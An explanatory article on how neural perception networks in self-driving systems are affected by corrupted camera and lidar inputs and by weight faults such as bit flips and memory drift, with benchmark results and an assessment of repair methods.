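# How neural networks for perception respond to faulty sensor inputs and random weight changes

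## What can go wrong in a perception network's inputs and weights?

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use such networks to find other road users, lane markings and clear road. The output depends on the sensor data, which change from moment to moment, and on the network's weights, which stay fixed after training and are stored in the vehicle computer's memory. Both can go wrong by accident. Fog or a dirty lens degrades the sensor data, and a stray particle or a weak memory cell can alter a weight.

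### Neurons, layers and weights

A neural network is built from artificial neurons, each of which is a small formula. A neuron multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds the products: z = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . A fixed nonlinear function σ then turns z into the output. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks*, write the full formula as y = σ(w·x + b). The bias b is also a learned number, and the points below about weights apply to biases too.

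An error can enter this sum through the inputs or the weights. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, so that z = 0.7. If a faulty sensor changes the first input to 3, z rises to 1.2. If the inputs are right but the first weight has changed to 0.75, z also rises to 1.2, so the neuron's output is the same for both errors.

Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights, called filters, across the whole image. *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception* (Munir, 2026) describes one such layer in the driving network YOLOP. It has 32 filters, each with 12 input channels and a 3×3 grid of weights per channel, for 108 weights per filter and 3,456 in total. Because a filter runs at every position, one wrong weight affects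 the whole image, unlike a speck of dirt on the lens, which affects only one patch.

During training, a program runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights. The vehicle's chip loads them into memory as binary numbers, often with eight bits per weight, and reads them again for every new frame. A weight perturbation is any change to the weights after training. One kind is a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0.

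### What a driving system takes in and gives out

A camera produces a grid of pixels. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses driving images of 1600×900 pixels from a car with six cameras. With three colour values per pixel, each image holds about 4.3 million numbers. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and the strength of the echo. Many vehicles also have radar, and many use an HD map, a detailed map of lanes, edges and signs that is either stored in advance or built while driving.

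Sensor fusion combines these data into one estimate. Some systems do this in a bird's-eye-view (BEV) network, which converts the data into a top-down picture of the surroundings. The outputs are fairly similar across systems. For example, YOLOP produces boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score, and separate masks for the drivable area and the lane lines. Planning software then uses these outputs to choose a path.

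YOLOP predicts boxes, lanes and free space using a shared first stage, the backbone, followed by a separate branch for each task. Munir points out that a damaged weight in the backbone can therefore disrupt all three outputs at once, while damage in a branch may affect only that branch's task.

### How inputs go wrong

A corruption is a change to a sensor's data caused by weather, dirt, hardware or transmission rather than chosen by an attacker. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults by root cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. They also released a toolkit for fault injection, which tests a system by deliberately introducing errors. The toolkit has 94 routines, each with four strength settings.

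Glare, low sun, raindrops, condensation and the loss of contrast in fog can all degrade camera images. Hardware faults include dead pixels and stripes across the image, and the beam of another car's lidar can permanently damage a camera's pixels. Calibration errors are harder to notice, because a camera that a bump has knocked out of line still produces a sharp picture, with everything slightly in the wrong place. Images can also be missing entirely. Xie and colleagues simulate both a camera crash, in which whole cameras go dark, and lost frames, in which images drop out at random. Their benchmark applies each corruption at three levels of severity, which for the crash are two, four and five missing cameras.

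*Robo3D* (2023), a lidar benchmark, simulates fog by multiplying the echo from an object at distance r by e^(−2αr), where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient and the factor 2 covers the trip out and back. If fog halves the echo from 40 metres, it leaves a quarter of the echo from 80 metres. Water droplets also reflect light, and where their echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a false point in the fog instead of the real one. Wet ground weakens echoes until some fall below the noise floor, dark cars return too little light, and pulses from other vehicles' lidars create stray points. Dust and insects on the sensor's surface block individual beams. Among the effects of ageing, Possenti and colleagues list weaker laser diodes, which shorten the range, and failing timing electronics, which drop frames.

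These faults can occur together. *MSC-Bench* (2025) combines a crashed camera or lost frames with a lidar fault such as crosstalk. Such combinations matter because sensor fusion relies on one sensor to compensate when another fails.

A stored map can be wrong even when no component has failed, because it still describes the old layout after roadworks move a lane or a crew repaints the markings.

### How weights go wrong

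The classic cause is a particle strike, in which a charged particle, often produced by cosmic rays, passes through the chip and frees enough electric charge to flip a bit without damaging the memory cell. A recent aviation case shows how seriously engineers take this mechanism, though it did not involve neural networks. In November 2025, after an incident with an A320, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to flight controls. About 6,000 aircraft needed software changes before they could carry passengers again, according to *When solar radiation grounds our planes* by ANSTO, Australia's nuclear science agency. Asianet Newsable reported that experts were divided on whether radiation caused the incident.

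Designers knowingly accept bit errors from low supply voltage because power consumption falls with the square of the voltage. Below a certain voltage, some memory cells stop holding their bits reliably. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, show that the bit error rate, the probability that any given stored bit is flipped, then grows exponentially as the voltage drops. A network that tolerates a bit error rate of 1% would let designers cut the memory's energy use by roughly 30%. Standard error-correcting memory is not enough at that rate, because it typically repairs one wrong bit per 64-bit word and 13.5% of words contain two or more.

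Chips also wear out. Sarmadi and colleagues describe how years of electrical stress slow transistors until a result is not ready when the clock ticks, so the circuit passes on a wrong value. In their simulation of an image classifier built entirely in hardware, moderate ageing at low voltage led to a 50% drop in accuracy. This is an error in the computation, since the stored weights can still be correct. *AFarePart* (2025) likewise distinguishes faults in stored weights from faults in activations, the intermediate values passed from one layer to the next. An activation fault behaves more like an input error that starts partway through the network.

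Analogue chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device, and that conductance drifts. *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA* (2025) reports that drift in existing resistive memory is generally less than 20% of the target value and occurs mostly early on. In the statistical model that *VeRA+* (2026) adopts, both the average drift and its spread grow with the logarithm of time, so they increase as much between one second and ten seconds as between one day and ten days. The model adds this drift to each stored value (an additive perturbation), then scales each device by a random factor with a spread of 5% (a multiplicative perturbation). Outright device failure is worse. In a guidance-and-control network simulated for *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), the error reached that of an untrained network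 once more than 10% of the devices had failed.

### How long an error lasts

An input error usually ends when the conditions that caused it do, but a changed weight affects the processing of every later input until something restores it. If a camera delivers ten images a second, a single flipped bit in a weight can contribute to 36,000 wrong computations in an hour, even when the images are clear. The error is also likely to be silent, meaning that it changes the output without causing a crash or a warning.

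The rule has exceptions on both sides, as the table shows.

| Error | Where it acts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Glare, fog, rain | Input | A change in the conditions |
| Lost camera frame | Input | The arrival of the next frame |
| Dust or insects on the lidar | Input | Cleaning |
| Dead pixel, worn laser | Input | Repair or replacement |
| Outdated map | Input | A map update |
| Bit flipped by a particle | Weight | Reloading the weights |
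| Cell too weak for the supply voltage | Weight | A higher voltage |
| Drift in analogue memory | Weight | Reprogramming the devices |

Reloading the weights does not fix a weak memory cell, because the same cell fails again at the same voltage. Analogue memory also has read noise, which *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) treats separately from drift. The stored value fluctuates around its resting level, so the weight error is slightly different at each reading.

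### Random errors and chosen errors

The causes described so far arise regardless of what the network computes. An attacker with access to the weights, however, can find the changes that raise the error most, using the same gradients that training uses to reduce it.

A few chosen bit flips in a network's weights can do far more damage than many random ones. Stutz and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a robust number format, random flips at a bit error rate of 0.5% raised the classification error from 4.32% to 11.28%. In a network with a million 8-bit weights, that rate means about 40,000 flipped bits. Up to 320 chosen flips pushed an undefended classifier above 90% error, which is no better than guessing. Training against such attacks reduced this error to 26.22%.

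*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average-case performance, or how often the classifier is right when corruptions are drawn at the frequency with which they occur. Adversarial robustness is worst-case performance, measured under the most harmful change within a small size limit. For example, a network might have 1,000 bits that could flip, of which one is fatal and the rest are harmless. A single random flip would ruin the network 0.1% of the time, while a flip chosen to do the most harm would ruin it every time. Neither rate can be worked out from the other without knowing how the harm is spread over the bits.

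Robustness to attacks also does not guarantee robustness to accidental faults. A network may withstand every small pixel change an attacker is allowed to make and still fail in fog, because fog changes the pixels far more. Average performance is the natural measure for accidental faults, but it is only as good as the assumed frequency of each fault. A benchmark that counts snow and glare equally does not match how often each occurs on the roads of any particular country.

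### Two scores: mAP and mCE

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard score for object detection. Evaluators sort the detector's boxes for one class by confidence and go down the list, counting a box as correct if it matches a real object closely enough. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The simplest version averages the precision at each real object found, counting zero for each object missed.

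Suppose a scene has four pedestrians and a detector outputs four boxes, the third of which is a false alarm. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and the missed pedestrian counts as 0, so the average precision is 2.75/4, or about 69%. Averaging this value over classes such as cars, pedestrians and bicycles gives mAP. Xie and colleagues report mAP alongside the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which also penalises errors in an object's position, size, orientation and speed.

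Mean corruption error (mCE) compares a model's errors on corrupted data with those of a reference model. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of corruption at five severities each. Write E(s,c) for the model's error rate at severity s of corruption c, and R(s,c) for the reference model's. Then:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [R(1,c) + … + R(5,c)]

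mCE = the average of CE(c) over all corruption types

Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 2.0. If the reference model's sum to 2.5, the corruption error for fog is 2.0/2.5 = 80%. Lower is better, and the reference model scores 100% by definition. Dividing by the reference model's sum keeps a hard corruption, such as fog, from counting for more than an easier one, such as a mild change in brightness.

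An mCE means little unless the reference model is named. Against a stronger reference whose errors sum to 1.6, the same model would score 125%. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and said any baseline would do. *Robo3D* uses two lidar networks, CenterPoint for detection and MinkUNet for segmentation, and three severities. An mCE of 80% on ImageNet-C therefore can't be compared with one of 80% on *Robo3D*, even though both are calculated the same way. Even within ImageNet-C, *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines, and it states where its AlexNet figures come from.

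A model can also have a low mCE simply because it makes fewer errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts that error for each model before dividing. ResNet-50, a later classifier, has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, but corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more.

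## How much does a damaged camera image change what a network detects?

ImageNet-C, the 2019 corruption benchmark, applies 15 types of corruption to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The types fall into four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital changes (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Many imitate the effects of a known physical cause. For example, low light produces Gaussian noise, and bit errors can produce impulse noise, which scatters specks over the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to measure how a network performs on damage it wasn't trained on.

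ResNet-50 made just over half as many errors as AlexNet on clean images, but its relative mCE of 105% means that corruption raised its error rate slightly more on average. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean images and about 79% of corrupted ones, averaged over the 15 corruptions, a rise of 35 percentage points. ResNet-50's error rose 37 points, from 23.9% to about 61%. Its error also varied widely between corruptions: it misclassified 32% of brightened images and 77% of those with impulse noise.

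Some other networks of the time had better relative robustness. DenseNet-121, in which later layers also receive the outputs of many earlier ones, was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a relative mCE of 92.8%. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, had a relative mCE of 80.1%. So the finding that relative robustness had barely changed applies to the progression from AlexNet to ResNet, but not to all networks.

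Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested networks on short image sequences in which each frame differs only slightly from the last. When the image was gradually rescaled, ResNet-18's top prediction changed between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time. A vehicle's camera produces this kind of sequence as the car approaches an object.

### Where networks stand now

The best networks no longer follow the 2019 pattern. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6% for a network with 7 billion weights that learned from unlabelled images, with a linear classifier trained on top. If AlexNet is the reference, as in the original definition, that corresponds to an error rate of roughly 15% on corrupted images, compared with 11.6% on clean ones. Corruption therefore raises this network's error rate by about 4 percentage points, compared with 37 for ResNet-50.

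Clean accuracy has also become a poor guide to robustness. In 2019, networks with similar clean error had similar corruption errors. In the *DINOv3* comparison, SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%), but its mean corruption error (mCE) is 30.0%. PEcore has nearly the same clean accuracy as SigLIP 2, at 89.3%, but an mCE of 22.7%.

Some of this progress may come from familiarity with the corruptions rather than robustness. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests networks on unfamiliar distortions, because training sets gathered from the web already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. They easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a very large web collection. They then built six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding the photograph as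 a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with image stickers.

One large network sorted clean images into 16 broad classes with 99.8% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 45.2% on mosaic distortions and 24.6% on sticker distortions. After training on these distortions, the same network reached 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained useful information. But Li and colleagues tested 19 people, and the best networks matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions. So familiarity with distortions explains part of the gain on ImageNet-C, and the rest appears to be a real improvement in recognizing distorted images.

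If a car's network performs well in rain because its training data contain plenty of rain, that is what the developers wanted. But if a network scores well on ImageNet-C because its training data contain similar corruptions, the score is weak evidence of how it will handle a fault that is rare in those data, such as stripes from a failing image sensor.

Small networks also do much worse. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests compact vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together, using versions that reduce the number of patches to save computation. They classified about 47–51% and 41–43% of images correctly at the highest severity of two newer corruption sets, and only 16–17% of images damaged by bit errors. A vehicle's computer must process images from several cameras many times a second, so these figures are probably a better guide to how networks in vehicles would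 perform than those of a 7-billion-weight network.

Models that answer questions about images show a similar spread. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) covers 49 corruptions. The most robust model on one of its question sets had an mCE of 62.9%, and the most robust model on another had 85.0%. Both figures are calculated relative to a different reference model from the one used for DINOv3.

### How a noisy image passes through the layers

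Noise is still among the more damaging corruptions. *SwordBench* (2026) finds that Gaussian noise visibly lowers the accuracy of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, from severity 3. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) describe the general mechanism in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*. A corruption shifts the input, which shifts the output of the first layer and then of each later layer, and this changes the final error.

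A 3×3 filter that responds to vertical edges adds the three pixels on the right and subtracts the three on the left, so its output on a patch of plain grey road is 0. Suppose every pixel then picks up independent random noise with a standard deviation of 10, on a scale of 0 to 255. The variances of the six pixels' errors add, even for the pixels the filter subtracts, so the output now varies with a standard deviation of 10 × √6, or about 24.5.

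Many convolutional networks then apply batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output:

z′ = (z − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that output over the training images, and both are fixed after training. This example leaves out the learned scale and offset that follow. Suppose μ = 0 and σ = 20. With the noise, the true standard deviation is √(20² + 24.5²) ≈ 31.6, but the layer still divides by 20. The values it passes to the next layer therefore have a standard deviation of 1.58 instead of 1, which is 58% larger than in training.

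ReLU comes next and replaces negative values with zero. Every output was zero on clean road, but on noisy road about half of the values are positive and pass through unchanged, so the average output is about 0.49. The noise averaged zero in the image, but after ReLU it produces a faint edge signal across the whole road surface. Filters in the next layer combine these false edges into larger false patterns.

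One repair, which Trinh and colleagues describe as effective, is to recalculate μ and σ from the corrupted images while the network is in use. In the example, this returns the spread to 1 but does not restore the contrast. A real edge with a response of 60 falls from 60/20 = 3.0 to 60/31.6 = 1.9, closer to the noise. The repair also cannot be used on networks without batch normalisation, such as standard vision transformers.

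The same filter shows why some corruptions that look drastic do little harm. Adding 40 to every pixel leaves its output unchanged, because 3 × 40 − 3 × 40 = 0, until pixels reach the maximum of 255. Blur hardly changes the overall brightness, but it spreads a sharp edge over many pixels, which weakens the response. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in driving networks. Motion blur shifted the distribution of pixel values the least of all their corruptions but still reduced performance a lot, while brightness changes and fog shifted it clearly and reduced performance the least.

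Blur is especially harmful to a network that recognises objects more by their texture, such as fur or tyre tread, than by their shape. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises the evidence for this texture bias and notes that blur removes the fine detail on which such a network depends. In a supporting experiment, training a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs plus versions repainted in other styles, which makes texture a poor clue to the class, lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 69.3%. Most of the error remained, so reliance on texture can explain only part of it.

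Newer networks seem to depend less on fine detail. *Align & Invert* (2025) compares the internal features of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, for 100 images and their blurred or low-resolution versions. The features of the degraded images stayed close to those of the originals even where the pixels had changed a great deal. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reviews work reporting that CLIP fares less well. As the damage gets more severe in that work, CLIP's features for different classes move closer together, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

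### Driving with six cameras

A driving network must find every road user and estimate its position, size and speed, rather than just name the main object in a photograph. *RoboBEV* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2023) tests networks on this task by applying eight corruptions to the nuScenes driving dataset: brightness, darkness, fog, snow, motion blur, reduced colour depth, dead cameras and lost frames.

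In their longer follow-up study, Xie and colleagues ran the test on 30 camera-only BEV models, and every model's performance dropped. The table gives the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) of three of the networks, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the three severities.

| Input | BEVFormer | DETR3D | BEVDet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.7 | 42.2 | 35.0 |
| Brightness | 41.8 | 40.0 | 26.0 |
| Fog | 40.7 | 39.1 | 25.7 |
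| Reduced colour depth | 35.1 | 31.8 | 24.4 |
| Dead cameras | 31.5 | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| Lost frames | 30.2 | 26.0 | 19.5 |
| Motion blur | 27.0 | 26.6 | 21.5 |
| Darkness | 25.2 | 27.9 | 14.1 |
| Snow | 18.6 | 19.1 | 9.7 |

For a safety assessment, the drop in NDS in the dead-camera row understates the problem. On average 3.7 of the six cameras are missing, or 61% of the views, yet BEVFormer keeps 61% of its score. It keeps this much because only half of NDS comes from mAP, and the other half comes from how accurately the network measures the objects it does find. A network with dead cameras can still score well on that second half while failing to detect a pedestrian on the blind side.

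Lost frames do at least as much harm as dead cameras in all three networks. This is a little surprising for BEVFormer, because it also uses earlier frames and could in principle use them to fill a gap.

A network that scores higher than another on clean images can lose its entire lead when the images are damaged. Sparse4D scores 54.4 on clean data, 12 points more than DETR3D, but it keeps only 55% of its score under corruption while DETR3D keeps 71%, so both end up at about 30. The smaller version of BEVerse also beats DETR3D on clean images, with a score of 46.7, but it keeps only 13% of that in the dark, while DETR3D keeps 66% of its own score.

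Part of the difference comes from how a network turns camera views into a top-down picture. BEVDet estimates the distance of every pixel and uses it to place the image features on the ground plane. BEVFormer and DETR3D skip this step and look up image features for positions or objects in 3D space. Xie and colleagues measured how much each corruption changed the distance estimates of BEVDepth, a close relative of BEVDet. Snow and darkness changed them most and also caused the largest losses in score. An error in distance puts an object's features in the wrong place, and later layers are unlikely to correct it.

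The effect of image damage also depends on the network's backbone, and which backbone is more robust varies with the type of damage. Xie and colleagues compared the internal features of two backbones, ResNet and VoVNet, on clean and damaged images. Snow changed ResNet's features by a relative error of 11.47 and VoVNet's by 4.17. Motion blur changed ResNet's features less than VoVNet's, with relative errors of 2.10 and 5.43. Detection scores followed the same pattern.

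Memory of earlier frames helps if a network uses enough of it. With dead cameras, the versions of SOLOFusion with only short or only long memory each keep 65% of their clean score, while the version that combines the two keeps 71%, the best result of all the networks. But memory can also carry errors forward. In BEVFormer, the error in the features grew from frame to frame as damaged images kept arriving, although it stayed smaller than it was without memory.

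Damaged images also make other outputs less accurate. For a network that produces a top-down map of nearby vehicles, the overlap between predicted and true vehicle areas fell from 0.348 on clean images to 0.177 in snow and 0.170 with lost frames.

### Rebuilding the scene from the previous frame

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses memory differently. It adds a module to an existing BEV network, and the module predicts what the current top-down features should be before it uses the damaged image.

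The prediction starts from the features reconstructed for the previous frame and from the car's own movement since then. A small transformer combines the two and produces the predicted features, f_pred. The module then searches the features of the current image, f_corrupt, for information that fits the prediction, and adds what it finds:

f_rec = f_pred + α · CrossAttn(f_pred, f_corrupt)

CrossAttn is the search step. The gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates for each frame, so that a badly damaged image can contribute less. During training, the current image is always corrupted, and the target is the features that the same network extracts from the clean image.

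Two preliminary experiments led to this design. Both measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true vehicle regions divided by the total area they cover, on a scale of 0 to 100. In one experiment, repairing the top-down features gave an IoU of 31.6, compared with 16.4 for repairing the camera-view features and 18.7 for repairing the final output. In the other, a prediction that left out the current image reached 30.1, while blending old features with the damaged current ones reached at most 22.3.

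Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on fog, brightness, lost frames and two kinds of deliberate attack, then tested it on corruptions that were not in its training data. They report that adding RESBev to BEVFormer raised NDS from 26.7 to 51.3 in darkness, from 30.2 to 50.9 in snow and from 29.8 to 51.2 with dead cameras. The score on clean images also rose slightly, from 51.8 to 53.3. BEVDiffuser, a rival method that removes noise from the features, scored 44.9 both in darkness and with dead cameras.

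The overhead is moderate. The number of weights grows from 69.1 million to 83.8 million, memory use rises from 8.4 to 9.8 gigabytes, and speed drops from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second. Both speeds are slow for driving, so the base network's speed is a bigger obstacle than the added slowdown.

The repaired scores call for caution because they hardly vary with the damage. With SimpleBEV as the base network, the clean IoU is 55.9, and the repaired IoU stays between 33.6 and 33.9 under every natural corruption at every severity, from light fog to four dead cameras. If the module drew much from the current image, it should do better in light fog. Most of its output probably comes from the prediction, which alone reaches an IoU of 30.1, compared with an average of 32.8 for the full module. A braking system most needs to detect cars that suddenly drive into the scene, and Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge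 that the prediction cannot anticipate them.

Another test, however, suggests that the forecast does draw on the corrupted images. When all 50 frames of a sequence were foggy, the IoU with the LSS base network fell only from 28.4 to 27.9. A forecast that took little from the images should have become outdated as traffic moved. The two results are hard to reconcile from average scores, but scoring only the vehicles that appeared after the corruption began would show whether the network still detects new vehicles in corrupted images.

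Without repair, one dark camera out of six cut the IoU of LSS from 33.0 to 14.2, far more than the loss of a sixth of the view would explain. The black image may add false features to the shared top-down picture. If so, leaving the dead camera out of the calculation might recover part of the loss without any prediction.

### Does training on corrupted images help?

The usual remedy is to damage some of the training images on purpose, a form of data augmentation. It works well against the corruptions used in training. When Xie and colleagues trained five BEV networks on their own corruptions, BEVFormer's score rose from 18.6 to 38.1 in snow and from 27.0 to 40.3 under motion blur.

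This training barely helped with missing images. BEVFormer's score with dead cameras rose only from 31.5 to 32.7, and DETR3D's score with lost frames fell slightly. This is probably because a network can learn to use the traces of a pedestrian that remain in a blurred image, whereas a dead camera provides no image. M-BEV, a method more specific to this problem, hides parts of the camera input during pre-training and makes the network fill them in. It raised the dead-camera score of PETR, another BEV network, from 23.5 to 27.6.

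The effect on clean images varies by model. BEVFormer's score barely changed (51.7 before and after), and DETR3D's rose a little. PETR's fell from 45.5 to 42.6 and BEVDet's from 35.0 to 33.3. PETR's average score under corruption improved by far more than 3 points, so the loss may still be worth accepting, but most driving takes place in good conditions, where developers will notice it.

Training on corrupted images may not help against corruptions that the training left out. Trinh and colleagues, whose own method perturbs the weights during training instead of the images, tested this with small image classifiers. They trained each network with a single corruption, applied to half of the images in every batch, and tested it on all the others. Training on a corruption helped against that corruption but could lower accuracy on clean images and on other corruptions. For one dataset, zoom blur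 was the best choice on average, but it still made the network worse on clean and brightened images.

Broader training recipes that mix many image changes avoid much of this harm and raise ImageNet-C scores. Trinh and colleagues cite Mintun and others, who attribute this success to the altered training images looking much like the ImageNet-C corruptions. Mintun's group then assembled ten new corruptions that were still difficult for networks trained with these recipes.

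*CrowdCC* (2026) tests networks that count people in crowds and compares how they respond to 253 pairs of image corruptions. If two corruptions hurt the same networks in the same way, their correlation is close to 1. Only lens flare and haze, which both reduce contrast, had a correlation above 0.9. The median for corruptions from different families was 0.506. Training a network on a few types of corruption is therefore unlikely to prepare it for the rest, although training on a well-chosen type might prepare it for a closely related one.

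Better pre-training seems to help where training on corrupted images alone falls short. Xie and colleagues replaced BEVDet's backbone with CLIP, which had learned from images across the internet. The swap alone helped little. They got better results by training the detection layers on top of a frozen CLIP and then adjusting the whole network, using corrupted images in both stages. On average, this network kept 84% of its clean score when images were corrupted, compared with 82% for the ordinary backbone trained on corrupted images and 59% for the ordinary backbone trained without them. Its clean score was 36.7, above the original 35.0. Most of the gain in robustness came from the corrupted images, but CLIP prevented the drop in clean score that they otherwise caused.

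If a network was trained on a benchmark's corruptions, its published score on that benchmark doesn't show how it would handle an unexpected fault. For this reason, Xie and colleagues advise against using such networks to compare designs on their test.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict real weather?

Nearly all of these results come from computer-generated damage. Synthetic fog is an image filter, so it doesn't add the wet roads, headlights and different traffic that come with real fog. If the two affect networks differently, a good benchmark score might be a poor predictor of performance on the road.

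Xie and colleagues compared the distributions of pixel values in their synthetic images with those in real adverse-weather images from the same places and found similar trends. This comparison is weak evidence that the synthetic images affect networks as real weather does, because their own motion blur result shows that the pixel distribution does not predict the loss in performance. *CrowdCC* adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected appearance statistics fall within the range of real photographs, but acknowledges that matching appearance does not show that networks would rank the same way in real weather.

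*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests whether synthetic and real corruptions rank networks in the same order. It uses networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and ACDC, a dataset of real fog, rain, snow and night images. Performance in synthetic snow correlated strongly with performance in real snow (0.867), but the correlation for fog was only 0.349. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.680.

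The weakest match was between synthetic brightness and real night, at 0.270. This somewhat understates how well synthetic testing works in general, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. RoboBEV has a separate darkness corruption, which should be a better stand-in for night. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) runs a similar comparison and concludes that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but finds only weak correlations for brightness and fog. That conclusion is too generous for driving, where fog and night are two of the conditions that matter most.

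The most direct evidence comes from real night and rain images in nuScenes. Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, a single-camera detector, only on daytime images. Its nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell from 38.7 by day to 8.5 at night, and its mean average precision (mAP) fell from 30.5 to 1.6, so it detected almost no objects at night. A second detector, trained only on dry-weather images, had an NDS of 38.5 in dry weather and 32.0 in rain.

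Adding synthetic corruptions to the training data raised the night score to 12.5 and the rain score to 33.0. Xie and colleagues present the night result as a 45.8% improvement and as evidence that their synthetic images are realistic. The benefit did transfer from synthetic to natural conditions, but augmentation recovered only about 13% of what the detector had lost at night and 15% of what it had lost in rain. In synthetic darkness, augmentation recovered 42% of BEVFormer's loss. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ and BEVFormer's training data were not limited to daytime. Still, a developer who had only the synthetic figure would probably expect far too much from augmentation on a real road at night.

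## What happens when lidar data are wrong or a whole sensor is lost?

Bad conditions change how many points a lidar scan contains and where they lie, because each point is recorded only when a laser pulse returns. A camera image, by contrast, has the same number of pixels however bad the picture is.

A lidar fires a short pulse of laser light and times the echo. If the echo arrives after time t, the object is at distance r = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and the division by 2 accounts for the return trip. An echo after 400 nanoseconds means the object is 60 metres away. The spinning lidar that recorded the nuScenes driving dataset has 32 lasers stacked at different angles and completes 20 scans a second. The lidar that recorded SemanticKITTI, another driving dataset, has 64 lasers and completes 10 scans a second.

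Snowflakes and fog droplets can add false points to a lidar scan, and points go missing when echoes are weak. Missing points are easy to overlook because a pulse that never comes back leaves the same gap in the data as one sent into open sky.

### The eight corruptions of Robo3D

*Robo3D* simulates these faults with eight corruptions in three groups. The atmospheric group consists of fog, snow and wet ground. The fog model weakens distant echoes and adds false points. The snow model scatters flakes around the car and calculates how much of each beam they block. The wet-ground model adds a film of water 0.2 to 1.2 millimetres deep, which makes patches of road vanish from the scan.

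The geometric group consists of motion blur and missing beams. Motion blur shifts every point at random, with a standard deviation of 20 to 40 centimetres on nuScenes. The missing-beam corruption deletes 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 beams.

The first corruption in the sensor group is crosstalk, in which a lidar picks up another car's pulse. If that pulse arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires its own, the lidar records a point 30 metres away, whether or not anything is there. *Robo3D* imitates this by moving a small share of the points far from their true positions. Incomplete echo deletes 75% to 95% of the points on vehicles, to imitate the loss that black paint can cause. The cross-sensor corruption imitates a switch to a lidar with lower resolution by deleting whole beams and then half of the remaining points.

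In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) ran newer networks on the same test sets. The table combines their results for HARP-NeXt with the original results for two older networks, CenterPoint and MinkUNet. CenterPoint detects objects and is scored by NDS. MinkUNet and HARP-NeXt do segmentation, labelling every point as car, road, pedestrian and so on, and are scored by IoU averaged over all classes (mIoU). All scores run from 0 to 100 and are averages over three severities.

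| Input | CenterPoint, nuScenes | MinkUNet, nuScenes | MinkUNet, SemanticKITTI | HARP-NeXt, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.0 | 75.8 | 62.8 | 77.1 |
| Fog | 35.0 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 72.2 |
| Wet ground | 45.4 | 73.9 | 54.0 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 31.2 | 40.4 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| Motion blur | 41.8 | 73.4 | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Missing beams | 35.2 | 68.5 | 56.3 | 67.8 |
| Crosstalk | 35.2 | 26.6 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
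| Incomplete echo | 32.5 | 63.8 | 54.4 | 56.1 |
| Cross-sensor | 25.8 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 39.6 |

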